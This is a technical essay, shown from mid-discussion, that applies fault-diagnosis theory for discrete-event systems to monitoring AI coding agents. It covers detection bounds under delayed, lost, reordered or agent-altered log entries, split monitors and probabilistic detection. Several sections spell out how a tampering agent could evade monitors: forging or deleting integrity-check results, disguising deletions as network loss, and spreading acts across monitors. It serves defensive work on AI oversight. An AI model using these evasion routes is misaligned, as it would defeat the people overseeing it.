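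Suppose the network sometimes drops the result of the coding agent's integrity check. After a tampered round, the log ends in *bad* or, if the result is missing, in *report*. After an honest round, it ends in *ok* or *report*. The two runs are confusable because both can produce the same log ending in *report*. A monitor that receives *bad* can still raise the alarm, but a detection bound has to hold for every log the harmful run might produce, including the one that ends in *report*.

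### Late entries

Suppose that entries arrive in the right order, but that up to *d* further events can happen before an entry reaches the monitor. After a run *s*, the monitor may then be missing entries from up to the last *d* events. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026; first presented in December 2024) applies the overlap condition to this case. The paper calls a system *K*^*T*-diagnosable if, *K* events after the fault, no harmless run is confusable with the harmful one. Here *T* measures how efficiently the network transmits entries, and *d* is the transmission distance divided by *T*, rounded up.

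Their example is an air heater. A sensor reports dust, the fan begins to vibrate, and then the fan clogs, which is the fault. The log doesn't record the vibration or the clogging. A temperature sensor then reports heat, and airflow readings follow. Without delays, the monitor can confirm the fault one event after it occurs, because heat follows dust only if the fan has clogged. If entries can be three events late, the monitor may still have only the dust reading three events after the fault, and a heater whose fan has not yet clogged can produce the same log. If entries can be at most two events late, the heat reading arrives within three events of the fault, so the monitor can always confirm the fault within that bound.

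Wang and colleagues test a bound with a delay observer, which resembles a diagnoser but stores two numbers with each possible state. The first counts the events since *f*. The second is infinite as long as some harmless run fits the log. When an entry rules out the last harmless run, the second number is set to *d*, and each further event lowers it by one. When it reaches zero, that entry must have arrived. The system meets the bound *K* if the second number has reached zero in every state that the agent can be in *K* events after *f*.

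For the coding agent with *d* = 2, the decisive entry is *bad*:

| Latest event | Events since *f* | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| *report* | 2 | infinite |
| *bad* | 3 | 2 |
| *edit* | 4 | 1 |
| *test* | 5 | 0 |

The least bound rises from 3 to 5. In general, if the least bound with a perfect log is *K*, a delay of up to *d* events raises it to exactly *K* + *d*, provided runs can continue. *K* + *d* events after the act, the monitor has received the log up to at least the *K*th event, which is enough to detect the act. One event earlier, it may have received the log only up to event *K* − 1, and for some harmful run that log also fits a harmless run.

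If a team has one monitor and its log entries stay in order, it can therefore run the twin-product test as if the log were perfect and add *d* to the result. The test takes polynomial time, whereas a delay observer tracks sets of states and can grow exponentially. *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the same overlap condition for several monitors, each with its own channel and maximum delay.

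Because *d* counts events, it depends on the agent's speed. If entries take up to five minutes to arrive and the agent produces ten events a minute, *d* is 50 and the coding agent's bound becomes 53. An agent that stops working produces no further events, so a limit of 50 events does not limit how long its last entries can take to arrive. The team also needs a limit in minutes.

### Entries that wait for a reader

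A complete log may also go unread for some time. This delay doesn't make any runs confusable, because the evidence is already recorded, so it doesn't affect whether a system is diagnosable. It adds to the response time *R*, which the team subtracts from the time before the damage becomes irreversible.

OpenAI's monitor reads its coding agents' work afterwards, and the company reported in March 2026 that higher-severity cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Suppose those 30 minutes start when a session ends, and an agent plants a backdoor ten minutes into a six-hour session. If the integrity check fails 20 minutes after the act, the log is conclusive at that point, but a person may not see the case until 6 hours and 20 minutes after the act. If the monitor read each entry as it arrived, and the 30 minutes started with the failed check, a person would see the case within 50 minutes of the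 act.

A faster integrity check would hardly help in the first case, because nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the session to end. A review that starts the moment a session ends may miss the last entries because they haven't arrived yet, so the reviewer should wait for the longest possible delivery time before treating the log as complete.

### Lost entries

A lost entry never arrives, so waiting for it does not help. Dong, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors*, give each event a set of possible readings, which can include no reading at all. The modeller then states which patterns of loss are possible. Three common ones are:

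- intermittent loss, in which a recorder can fail and recover at any time
- permanent loss, in which a recorder that fails never works again
- bounded loss, in which a channel drops at most *k* entries in a row, the case that Oliveira, Cabral and Moreira studied in *K-loss robust codiagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2022).

When intermittent loss has no limit, the modeller can test for diagnosability by marking every unreliable entry as unobservable and running the usual twin-product search. If a harmful run and a harmless run can leave the same log, their logs still match after the modeller deletes the unreliable entries from both. Conversely, if the logs match after the deletion, the two runs leave the same log when the channel drops all of those entries. The test assumes that a channel able to drop an entry once can drop it every time. The result is the same for permanent loss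 if the recorder can fail before the run begins.

In the coding agent's case, the result depends on which entries the channel can drop.

| Entries the channel can drop | Most losses in a row | Least bound |
|---|---|---|
| *test* and *report* | no limit | 3 |
| *bad* only | no limit | 4 |
| *ok* and *bad* | no limit | none |
| *ok* and *bad*, on their own channel | *k* | 3 + 4*k* |
| all entries, on one shared channel | 1 | none |

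If the channel can drop only *bad*, detection is delayed by just one event. An honest round always leaves *ok* between *report* and the next *edit*, so an *edit* directly after *report* proves tampering. If the channel can also drop *ok*, an honest run and a tampering run can both leave *edit*, *test*, *report* over and over, so the detection delay has no bound.

Suppose that *ok* and *bad* have their own channel, which drops at most *k* results in a row. In the worst case, it drops the first *k* results after *f*. The check first produces *bad* three events after *f* and repeats every four events, so the first *bad* guaranteed to get through comes 3 + 4*k* events after *f*. Until then, an honest agent whose results were dropped in the same rounds leaves the same log. The bound is the same if the agent can skip up to *k* checks in a row.

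The last row shows why the results need a separate count. If all four kinds of entry share a channel that never drops two in a row, the channel can still drop the result in every round, because *edit*, *test* and *report* arrive between one result and the next. A network team's accurate assurance that it never loses two consecutive entries therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor receives any results.

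The agent's software can limit losses. If the log server confirms each result it receives, the software can block the next round after *k* + 1 results without a confirmation and let the agent continue only when the server has the latest result. As with the limit on skipped checks, the agent must have no control over this rule.

Engineers often know that someone will repair a failed recorder but not how long the repair will take. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems under Non-Deterministic Observations with Output Fairness*, argue that the usual treatment of intermittent loss is too strict for this case, because a system can fail the test solely because of a run in which the recorder never works again. They assume instead that if an entry has infinitely many chances to get through, it gets through infinitely often. Under this assumption, the coding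 agent's monitor eventually receives *bad*, but the wait has no fixed limit, as with an audit promised only "eventually".

The general test by Dong, Yin and Li handles any pattern of loss that the modeller can write in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or next. The statement is translated into a Büchi automaton with *X* states, and for an agent with *Q* states the twin product has at most 4*Q*²*X*² states. For the eight-state coding agent and a limit of four losses, a counter with five values is enough, so *X* is 5 and the twin product has at most 6,400 states. *X* can grow exponentially with the length of the statement, so complicated assumptions about the recorder can add more states than a complicated agent does.

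The monitor also has to allow for lost entries while it runs. If a result goes missing and *edit* follows *report* directly, a diagnoser built for a perfect log ends up with an empty set and signals that the log doesn't fit the model. To avoid this, the monitor must allow for *ok* and *bad* happening with or without a log entry, and count how many results in a row have been lost in each possible run.

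*Codiagnosability of networked discrete event systems subject to communication delays* (Nunes, Moreira and colleagues, 2018) studies systems in which delays and losses can occur together. For the coding agent, the combined bound is 3 + 4*k* + *d* events. With one possible loss (*k* = 1) and a delay of up to two events (*d* = 2), the monitor needs nine events.

### Entries in an uncertain order or with uncertain content

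When log entries come from several machines, differences in clocks or delivery times can hide their true order. Su and colleagues model this by letting up to *ℓ* neighbouring entries arrive as an unordered group.

The coding agent's monitor loses little, because *bad* proves tampering wherever it appears in a group. In the merge rule example, however, the only evidence that the agent has switched off the rule is a merge that comes before its approval. If the two entries arrive as an unordered pair, the honest and harmful runs leave the same log. Timestamps solve this only if the entries are further apart than the clocks can disagree. If the clocks can differ by two seconds, a merge one second before its approval may appear to come after it. A single server that received and numbered both requests would settle the order.

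Su and colleagues treat uncertain content in a similar way. The modeller lists which entries the monitor might mistake for one another or for noise, and gives each possible mistake a distance that represents how unlikely it is. The largest uncertainty under which a system remains diagnosable measures its robustness. The system in their main example remains diagnosable with unordered pairs of entries, but not with unordered groups of three or with any confusion between its two most similar entries. A team can use this measure to decide whether it needs better recording equipment or could manage with something cheaper.

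Both tests extend the twin product. For *n* states and *e* kinds of entry, the test for uncertain content takes time proportional to *n*⁴*e*, and the test for uncertain order within groups of *ℓ* entries takes time proportional to *n*⁴*e*^*ℓ*. With 20 kinds of entry, *e*^*ℓ* is 400 for pairs and 3.2 million for groups of five.

Uncertain content matters when an AI model translates an agent's output into event names for a diagnoser. The direction of a mistake determines its effect:

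- If the translator can read *bad* as *ok*, a tampered agent can leave an honest log for ever. No bound exists, but an entry *bad* is still proof.
- If it can read *ok* as *bad*, an honest agent can leave any log that a tampered one can, so *bad* proves nothing.
- If it can only fall back on *unclear*, and does so at most *k* times in a row, the bound is 3 + 4*k*, as it is for lost results.

A translator that flags uncertainty is therefore more useful for a guarantee than one that always picks the more likely name, even if the second is right more often.

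### Entries the agent can change

Networks drop entries regardless of their content, but an agent that can edit its log could change exactly the entries that would expose it. Suppose the agent can delete, replace or invent some kinds of entry, while the other kinds are protected from it. It can then make the log of a harmful run match the log of a harmless run if and only if the two runs have the same protected entries.

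Detection therefore requires that the protected entries alone separate every harmful run from every harmless one by the deadline. The modeller can check this by marking every entry the agent can change as unobservable and then running the twin-product test. If the agent is limited in how it can change entries, for example if it can delete them but not invent them, the test may be stricter than necessary, but a system that passes is still diagnosable by the deadline.

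Protecting one log entry can be enough to keep the detection delay bounded. The bound is still 3 if the coding agent can rewrite *edit*, *test* and *report* but not the result of the integrity check. If it can rewrite only that result, no bound exists, even though the other three entries in each round are genuine. Anything the agent writes itself, including its reports and its chain of thought, counts as an entry it can change.

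The control literature usually considers an outside attacker who has broken into a sensor network. Lin, Lafortune and Wang (2024), in *Diagnosability and Attack Detection for Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*, assume the attacker controls the channel between the sensors and the diagnoser and can replace the compromised entries. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (2022) likewise distinguishes entries an attacker can change from those that always arrive unchanged. Zhang, Seatzu and colleagues, in *Sensor and Actuator Attacks in Discrete Event Systems*, describe work from 2018 that defines a controller's robustness relative to a set of protected events.

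*Fault Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems Under Sensor Attack* (Kang, 2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for diagnosability under such attacks. A search can check this condition in time polynomial in the size of the system. If the system doesn't meet it, the search finds a pair of ambiguous runs, as the ordinary twin-product test does. With an AI agent, the attacker is also the monitored system. A worst-case test can allow for this because it considers every harmful run together with every change the agent could make to the log.

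Some protections limit the agent to deleting entries, which is easier to handle than alteration. If the machine that runs the integrity check signs each result with a key the agent cannot access, and each signature covers a serial number, the agent cannot forge *ok* or reuse an old one, though it may still be able to delete *bad*. If honest results never go missing and the other entries are safe, the missing result exposes the agent at the next *edit*, so the bound is 4. If the network also loses honest results, the agent's deletions can pass for ordinary losses, and the team again needs a limit, which the agent cannot change, on how many results in a row can go missing.

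A signature shows which machine wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. If the agent can alter the reviewed source that the check uses for comparison, the machine will sign a false *ok*. Storage that only allows additions stops the agent from deleting old entries, but not from adding false ones. When the modeller marks an entry as protected, the claim has to cover everything that determines its content, from the files the check reads to the server that stores the result.

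## Several monitors that each see part of the activity

Even when every log entry is genuine and arrives on time, one monitor may not receive them all. A company may use separate monitors for its code repository, network and login server. It may keep their logs apart because combining them would be expensive or because some contain private data. An agent can also spread its work over several accounts, and several agents can share a task, with a separate monitor for each account or agent.

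### At least one monitor must detect the act

A system is codiagnosable if, for every harmful act, at least one of the monitors detects it alone within the bound. As before, no monitor may raise a false alarm. If *P*ᵢ is the projection that erases everything monitor *i* does not receive, the condition is

(∃*K*) (∀*s* ∈ Ψ(*f*)) (∀*t* ∈ *L*/*s*) [ |*t*| ≥ *K* ⇒ (∃*i*) *D*ᵢ ],

where *D*ᵢ is the condition that every run *w* in *L* with *P*ᵢ(*w*) = *P*ᵢ(*st*) contains *f*. With only one monitor, this is the 1995 definition.

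Because "there is an *i*" comes after *s* and *t*, different monitors may detect different runs. Suppose an agent can either plant a backdoor or log in with a stolen password, and the modeller labels both acts *f*. One monitor reads the results of the integrity check and detects only the backdoor, while another reads the login server's log and detects only the stolen password. The system is codiagnosable even though neither monitor is enough alone. Each monitor can run a diagnoser on its own log, and an alarm from any of them is proof that *f* occurred, so they don't need to communicate.

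### Two monitors that miss what their joint log shows

In an invented example, an agent submits one of two versions of a program for review, and the review system logs *a1* or *a2*. A separate system deploys the program and logs *b1* or *b2*. An honest agent deploys the version the reviewer approved. The harmful act *f* swaps in the other version after the review. Both systems then log *done* at regular intervals indefinitely. Monitor A reads the review log and monitor B reads the deployment log.

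| Run | Log of monitor A | Log of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| *a1*, *b1*, *done*, … | *a1*, *done*, … | *b1*, *done*, … |
| *a2*, *b2*, *done*, … | *a2*, *done*, … | *b2*, *done*, … |
| *a1*, *f*, *b2*, *done*, … | *a1*, *done*, … | *b2*, *done*, … |
| *a2*, *f*, *b1*, *done*, … | *a2*, *done*, … | *b1*, *done*, … |

Anyone who could read both logs would detect the swap one event after *f*, because honest runs never combine *a1* with *b2* or *a2* with *b1*. Neither monitor can detect it alone, however long it waits, because an honest agent can also leave *a1* in monitor A's log or *b2* in monitor B's.

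Three runs show that the system fails. The harmful run *a1*, *f*, *b2* looks to monitor A like the honest run *a1*, *b1*, and to monitor B like the honest run *a2*, *b2*. Monitor A could rule out the second honest run and monitor B could rule out the first, but neither has access to the other's log. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) proves that, in general, a bound fails exactly when some harmful run that has passed it leaves each monitor with the same log as some harmless run, possibly a different one for each monitor. An auditor therefore needs up to *n* + 1 runs to show engineers why a design with *n* monitors fails, compared with two for a single monitor.

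### Knowing that the act happened and knowing that it did not

A team may also want its monitors to confirm, during a harmless run, that nothing harmful had happened as of *K* steps earlier. Researchers call this negative diagnosability and call detection within *K* steps positive diagnosability. For a single monitor the two are equivalent, because both fail in the same case, when a harmful run and a harmless run have the same log *K* steps after the harmful act. The monitor can then neither raise the alarm on the first run nor clear the second.

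This argument fails with several monitors. Positive detection fails if one harmful run has a harmless lookalike for each monitor, meaning a harmless run that looks the same to that monitor, and negative detection fails if one harmless run has a harmful lookalike for each monitor. Runs that make one kind of detection fail need not make the other fail, because the lookalikes match the original run but need not match each other. Bollig gives three small systems that show that one property can hold without the other. Every monitor in these systems can count the steps, so a step that leaves no entry still appears as a blank.

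The first system corresponds to an agent that steals a key without the theft being logged, then uses the key at the next step on either server 1 or server 2. Each server has its own monitor, and one of them records the use, so the group always detects the theft one step after it happens. But while both logs are blank, neither monitor can confirm on its own that no theft has occurred. Monitor 1 cannot rule out that a key was stolen long ago and used on server 2, and monitor 2 cannot rule out the same for server 1.

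In the second, an honest job registers with either server 1 or server 2 when it starts, and a rogue job registers with neither. When a job registers with a server, that server's monitor can confirm at once that the job is honest. A rogue job leaves both logs blank, so to each monitor it looks like an honest job that registered with the other server. The group can therefore clear every honest job but never raise the alarm about a rogue one.

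Bollig's third system has neither property, because each monitor records the same entries in the harmful and harmless runs. Both kinds of detection also fail in the swapped version, although the joint log there is conclusive.

Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, study a condition called "at least one can tell", which requires the monitors both to raise alarms about bad runs and to confirm good ones. After any run, at least one monitor must be able to tell whether the run was good or bad. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether a finite automaton meets this condition, and that if it does, each monitor needs only finite memory. The condition allows no delay, so it is stricter than necessary for a team that can wait a few steps. A team that wants both alarms and confirmations should test for both, since having one does not guarantee the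 other.

### How hard it is to check

The test for codiagnosability extends the twin product. Cassez's version uses one full copy of the automaton, which can commit *f*, and an honest copy for each monitor, which cannot. When an event appears in monitor *i*'s log, the full copy and honest copy *i* must take it together. They can take other events separately. The system is not codiagnosable if the product can reach a cycle in which the full copy has committed *f* and keeps moving. In the version-swap example, the product reaches such a cycle after *b2*, because all three copies can log *done* forever.

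If the automaton has *Q* states, the full copy needs 2*Q* states to record whether *f* has happened, each of the *n* honest copies has *Q*, and a flag records whether the full copy moved last. The product therefore has at most 4*Q*^(*n* + 1) states. By the same argument as for one monitor, a codiagnosable system has a bound of at most 2*Q*^(*n* + 1) events. Cassez prints the exponent as *n*, but the product contains *n* + 1 copies. The table shows the worst case for an automaton with 1,000 states, on a computer that examines a billion combinations a second.

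| Monitors | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 0.004 seconds |
| 2 | 4 billion | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 4 trillion | 67 minutes |
| 4 | 4 thousand trillion | 46 days |
| 5 | 4 million trillion | 127 years |

This explains why the literature seems to contradict itself. For any fixed number of monitors, the test takes polynomial time, but that time grows exponentially as monitors are added. According to Bollig's notes, earlier work established polynomial-time procedures for codiagnosability, which is true if the number of monitors is fixed. A 2011 paper by Moreira, Jesus and Basilio has "polynomial time" in its title, but Zhang pointed out in a 2026 note that its algorithm takes exponential time when the number of monitors isn't fixed, and that a polynomial one is unlikely to exist.

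Cassez proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of monitors can vary. The best known upper bound had been exponential time. The problem is in PSPACE because a nondeterministic search only has to store a few lists of *n* + 1 states. In *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction*, Zhang gives a polynomial-memory test that also works for automata with silent loops or runs that end. Finding the smallest bound on the delay also takes polynomial memory, using binary search. Cassez shows that the problem is also PSPACE-complete for timed automata, even with one monitor.

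### Why many monitors make the problem hard

The hardness proof starts from a problem that Dexter Kozen showed to be PSPACE-complete, which is to decide whether all the finite automata in a given list accept a common string. Finding a string that one automaton accepts is easy, but the shortest string that all of them accept may be extremely long even if every automaton is small.

Cassez turns the list into a system with one monitor for every automaton except the first. In a slightly adapted form, the system begins by choosing a branch:

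- In the harmful branch, it logs a string that the first automaton accepts. It then commits *f* and logs *done* for ever.
- In harmless branch *i*, it passes through an event called *gate i*, logs a string that automaton *i* accepts, and then logs *done* for ever.

The choice of the harmful branch leaves no entry. Monitor *i* sees every entry except *gate i*.

Suppose the system takes the harmful branch and logs the string *w*. Monitor *i* can rule out every other monitor's harmless branch, because it would have seen the gate. The only harmless explanation left is branch *i*, which is possible exactly when automaton *i* accepts *w*. If every automaton accepts *w*, no monitor can detect the harmful run, however many times *done* repeats. Otherwise, at least one monitor detects the harmful run at the first *done*. The system is therefore codiagnosable exactly when no string is accepted by every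 automaton.

A counting example shows how long the deceptive run can be. Suppose the strings consist of ticks. The first automaton accepts any positive multiple of 2 ticks, and the other five accept positive multiples of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 respectively. The six automata have 47 states in total, but the shortest run that deceives all five monitors is 30,030 ticks long. Someone who tested the design on runs of up to 30,000 ticks would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

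The same difficulty affects controllers that share the job of blocking harmful events. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (Rohloff, Yoo and Lafortune, 2003) also uses the intersection of automata to prove that a related question about such controllers is PSPACE-complete.

### Letting a coordinator combine reports

If no monitor can detect the act alone, each could send a report to a coordinator. Suppose each report is a single bit, which the monitor chooses based on its entire log. The coordinator applies a fixed rule to the current bits and keeps no record of earlier ones.

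If the coordinator raises the alarm when any monitor sends 1, the result is codiagnosability again, and the stolen key is detected. If it raises the alarm only when all monitors send 1, it can detect the rogue job. Each monitor sends 1 unless the job registered with its server, so only a job that registered with neither server produces two 1s.

Neither rule works for the swapped version, but exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 exactly when two bits differ, does. Each monitor sends 0 until *done*, then sends 0 for version 1 and 1 for version 2. After *done*, the bits differ only if the agent swapped the versions, so the coordinator detects the swap two events after *f*. The monitors wait for *done* because comparing versions after the review but before the deployment could cause a false alarm.

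This works because there is only one deployment. If the agent makes ten, there are 1,024 possible sequences of reviewed versions, and a single pair of current bits is not enough to determine whether the reviewed and deployed sequences are the same. A coordinator could detect any difference if it received new bits after each deployment and kept the alarm on after the first mismatch.

### What no algorithm can decide

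No program can correctly decide, for every automaton, whether suitable reporting rules exist. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) proves this even for two monitors, one-bit reports and a coordinator that uses XOR.

The proof uses a problem about rewriting words. A Thue system is a finite list of two-way replacement rules, such as "*ab* can become *ba*" and "*c* can become *bb*". With these rules, *abc* can become *bac* and then *babb*. Emil Post proved in 1947 that no algorithm can decide, for every such list and every two words *α* and *β*, whether *α* can become *β*.

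Yin builds a system that spells out one word to monitor 1 and another to monitor 2, then shows both an end marker. It has three kinds of branch, and the monitors can't see which one it has taken:

- Both monitors receive the same word, which can be any word at all. These runs are harmless.
- The monitors receive two words that differ by one use of a replacement rule. These runs are also harmless.
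- Monitor 1 receives *α* and monitor 2 receives *β*. Only this run is harmful.

With XOR, the two bits must be equal after a harmless run. The first kind of branch therefore forces the monitors to send the same bit for the same word, so each word has a single bit. The second kind forces words that differ by one replacement to have the same bit, so any two words that can be turned into each other by a series of replacements must also have the same bit. The third kind requires *α* and *β* to have different bits.

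If *α* can become *β*, these demands conflict, and no reporting rules exist. If it can't, the monitors can meet all the demands by sending 0 for every word that *α* can become and 1 for every other word. A program that decided whether reporting rules exist would therefore solve Post's problem. The system needs only finitely many states, because it sends matching letters to the two monitors in turn and has to store only its place in the rule it is using.

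Yin turns this into a question about detection by adding the hidden act *f* after the harmful run and a hidden harmless event after each of the other runs. A padding event that both monitors see then repeats forever. If suitable rules exist, the coordinator detects *f* after one padding event. Otherwise, it cannot guarantee detection within any bound, because the padding gives the monitors no new evidence.

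The theorem concerns only whether reporting rules exist. If an engineer proposes particular rules with finite memory, an auditor can combine them with the automaton and check every reachable state, as with a single monitor. The theorem also allows rules that no computer could carry out, because working out what *α* can become may be impossible.

Yin points out that limiting each monitor's memory makes the number of candidate rules finite, so a search is possible in principle. But two monitors, each with four memory states and five kinds of entry, already have about 3 × 10²⁶ possible pairs of one-bit reporting rules. A search that tries larger and larger memories would eventually find finite-memory rules if any exist, but would never stop if none do.

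The "any" and "all" rules avoid this difficulty because each gives monitors a best way to report. Under "any", a monitor should send 1 whenever its log proves that the act occurred, since sending 1 less often can only miss more acts and sending it more often causes false alarms. The auditor therefore has only one set of reports to test. With XOR, changing a 0 to a 1 can create or cancel an alarm, depending on what the other monitor sends, so no way of reporting is best in every case.

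### Pooling the logs

Tripakis had already shown that the question is undecidable even when each monitor sends the coordinator its entire log rather than one bit, if the logs arrive separately and nothing shows the order of entries across them. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) attribute this to the length of the observations.

The difficulty arises in the twin-product search, which compares two runs by matching their entries in both logs. One run may produce a thousand entries for monitor A before any for monitor B, while the other produces them in the opposite order. The search then has to store a backlog of unmatched entries, which can grow without limit. Codiagnosability avoids this because each honest copy has to match only one log.

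An example from Tripakis and Rudie can be restated in terms of approvals to use a restricted tool. An honest agent gets an approval, logged as *a*, before each use of the tool, logged as *b*. A harmful agent uses the tool again without a new approval, as in the run *abb*. Monitor A sees only the approvals and monitor B sees only the uses. In *abb*, monitor A sees one approval, as in the honest run *ab*, and monitor B sees two uses, as in the honest run *abab*, so neither monitor alone can detect the unapproved use. A coordinator with both complete logs can detect it by comparing the number of approvals with the number of uses, but those counts can grow without limit. If the coordinator receives the entries in a single ordered log, it only has to check whether one *b* directly follows another.

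Pooling the raw logs therefore solves the problem only if they keep a common order. The coordinator is then a single monitor with a single log, so the ordinary twin-product test applies and takes polynomial time. The order can be the only evidence of sabotage. In the earlier merge example, an agent switches off a rule and merges its code before the approval. If one monitor logs merges and another logs approvals, each complete log contains one entry whether or not the agent was honest.

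| What the coordinator uses | Detects the swapped version? | Detects the early merge? | Can an algorithm decide every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from any monitor | no | no | yes |
| One bit from each monitor, with XOR | yes | no | no |
| Complete logs without a common order | yes | no | no |
| One ordered log | yes | yes | yes |

The monitors can send their entries in batches instead of immediately. If they send their logs after at most a fixed number of events, and the coordinator knows which batches belong together, the backlog can never exceed one batch and the search is finite again. The coordinator may still miss a change in the order of events within a batch, and batching adds to the detection delay.

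A single ordered log takes more bandwidth and storage than short reports. The logs of the 1,000 agents grow by 25 gigabytes a day, while one bit per entry would come to about 6 megabytes a day. Ordering the entries also requires a common numbering or sufficiently accurate clocks, and the coordinator must wait for the slowest channel before it can rely on that order.

Privacy may be a harder problem than volume. A pooled log would combine user data with records from other systems, so whoever held it could connect a person's activity across all of them. User data already led some Anthropic employees to opt out of the company's AI supervisor. A pooled log would also give an agent that wanted to hide its actions one place to attack.

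Teams often don't need to pool all their log entries. In the swapped-version example, the review and deployment systems could each send a fingerprint of the program, so the coordinator could compare the versions without receiving the code. The modeller runs the ordinary test using only the entries that the teams are willing to share as the log. If the system passes, the teams have a working monitor and no longer need to know whether more sophisticated reporting rules exist. If it fails, the modeller can use the two runs that the test returns to see which further entries would be worth sharing.

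## Detection by probability, and false alarms

A detection bound has to hold for every run in the automaton, even one in which a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. Someone who knows how likely the runs are can instead let the monitor miss its deadline with a small probability, or let it raise alarms that are very likely, but not certain, to be right. *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems* (Thorsley and Teneketzis, 2005) develops both ideas for automata whose transitions have probabilities.

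### Certain alarms after an uncertain wait

Suppose the monitor's software, rather than the coding agent, now decides whether to skip the integrity check. After each report, it runs the check with probability 0.2, independently of earlier rounds. The software could still skip the check every time, so a tampered agent can leave the same log as an honest one forever, and no bound on the detection delay exists.

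Such a run is improbable, though. The first draw takes effect three events after *f*, and another follows every four events. If the backdoor stays in place, it goes undetected through 14 draws with probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044, so the monitor detects it within 4 × 14 − 1 = 55 events with probability 0.956. Reaching 99% takes 83 events, and 99.9% takes 123.

Thorsley and Teneketzis call a system like this A-diagnosable. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, restate the definition, which in the notation of the 1995 one is

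(∀*ε* > 0) (∃*N*) (∀*s* ∈ Ψ(*f*)) (∀*n* ≥ *N*) [ Pr(*D* fails after *st*, given *s* and |*t*| = *n*) < *ε* ].

As before, *D* holds when every run that fits the log contains *f*, so false alarms are still ruled out. For any tolerated chance of a miss *ε*, there must be a number of events *N* after which the chance that the monitor is still uncertain stays below *ε*. In the example, *ε* = 0.05 gives *N* = 55.

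The exact probabilities do not affect whether a system is A-diagnosable. Masopust and Yin give an equivalent condition without probabilities: after every harmful run, at least one possible continuation must prove that the act happened. This condition is sufficient because a finite automaton has only finitely many combinations of the agent's state and the honest states that fit the log. If proof is possible from all of them, there are a number of steps *k* and a probability *p* > 0 such that, from any of them, proof arrives within *k* steps with probability at least *p*. The chance of no proof after *j* stretches of *k* steps is then at most (1 − *p*)^*j*, which shrinks towards zero as *j* grows.

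A modeller can therefore determine whether a system is A-diagnosable without measuring the probabilities, but learns little from this about how long detection will take. If the check ran with probability 0.001, the system would still be A-diagnosable, but reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 2,995 rounds, or nearly 12,000 events. A team should also ask for the distribution of the delay. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows that the mean and standard deviation of the delay are easy to compute. If the check runs with probability 0.2, the mean delay is 19 events and the standard deviation is about 18.

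A monitor may also need to confirm that honest runs are honest. *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* (Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux, 2014) distinguishes two versions of this requirement. The weaker version requires that, with probability 1, an honest run produces an infinite log that no harmful run could produce. The coding agent meets it, because each *ok* rules out tampering in all earlier rounds and another *ok* almost surely comes. The stronger version requires that, from some point on, the log so far is always enough to clear the agent. The coding agent fails this version because every new *edit* is a new opportunity to tamper.

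### Alarms that may be wrong

AA-diagnosability also drops the demand for proof. It replaces *D* with a condition *D*_α, which holds when the probability that *f* has happened, given the log, exceeds a threshold *α*:

(∀*ε* > 0) (∀*α* < 1) (∃*N*) (∀*s* ∈ Ψ(*f*)) (∀*n* ≥ *N*) [ Pr(*D*_α fails after *st*, given *s* and |*t*| = *n*) < *ε* ].

With *α* = 0.99, the monitor may raise the alarm once the harmful act is more than 99% likely given the log. The definition requires this to work for every *α* below 1, so a team that wants fewer false alarms can always raise *α* and wait longer.

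*Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction* (Haddad, 2026) gives a small example that has one of the two properties but not the other. In a version adapted to a coding agent, the agent first secretly plants a backdoor with probability 1/2. After that, the log records only whether each build was fast or slow. Each build is slow with probability 1/4 if the agent is honest and 3/4 if it planted the backdoor, independently of the other builds.

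Either kind of agent can produce any sequence of *fast* and *slow*, so no log is ever proof and the system is not A-diagnosable. The evidence still accumulates. If *slow* entries outnumber *fast* ones by *d*, the probability that the agent is honest is

1 / (1 + 3^*d*).

At a lead of 5, the chance that the agent is honest is 0.4%, and a tampered agent's lead grows on average by one every two builds. The system is therefore AA-diagnosable. A monitor that raises the alarm after 20 builds if at least 12 were slow detects 95.9% of tampered agents and raises a false alarm for 0.09% of honest ones.

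Unreliable records can have a similar effect. Thorsley and colleagues, who had nuclear facilities in mind, let a sensor miss or misreport an event with known probabilities. They build the sensor's errors into the automaton, so an event with three possible readings becomes three arrows. The ordinary definitions then apply. If the network independently loses 10% of the integrity check's results, the chance of detecting the backdoor in each round falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Reaching a 95% chance of detection takes 63 events instead of 55, but a *bad* result still proves there is a backdoor.

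If the check instead reports *bad* for 1% of honest builds, *bad* results no longer prove that there is a backdoor, so the system is no longer A-diagnosable. It can still be AA-diagnosable, because a lasting backdoor keeps failing the check and honest builds rarely fail twice in a row. This depends on the errors being independent. If a compiler update made every honest build fail, it would produce the same run of *bad* results as a backdoor, and more checks would raise the monitor's estimated probability of a backdoor even though there was none.

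### Which requirements an algorithm can check

Adding probabilities to a finite automaton does not make its verdict uniformly easier or harder to compute.

| Requirement | False alarms | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, as in 1995 | none | polynomial time |
| A-diagnosability | none | PSPACE-complete |
| Alarms with error at most *ε*, for one chosen *ε* | up to *ε* | undecidable |
| AA-diagnosability, with a separate wait for each harmful run | as rare as required | polynomial time |
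| AA-diagnosability, with one wait for all harmful runs | as rare as required | undecidable |

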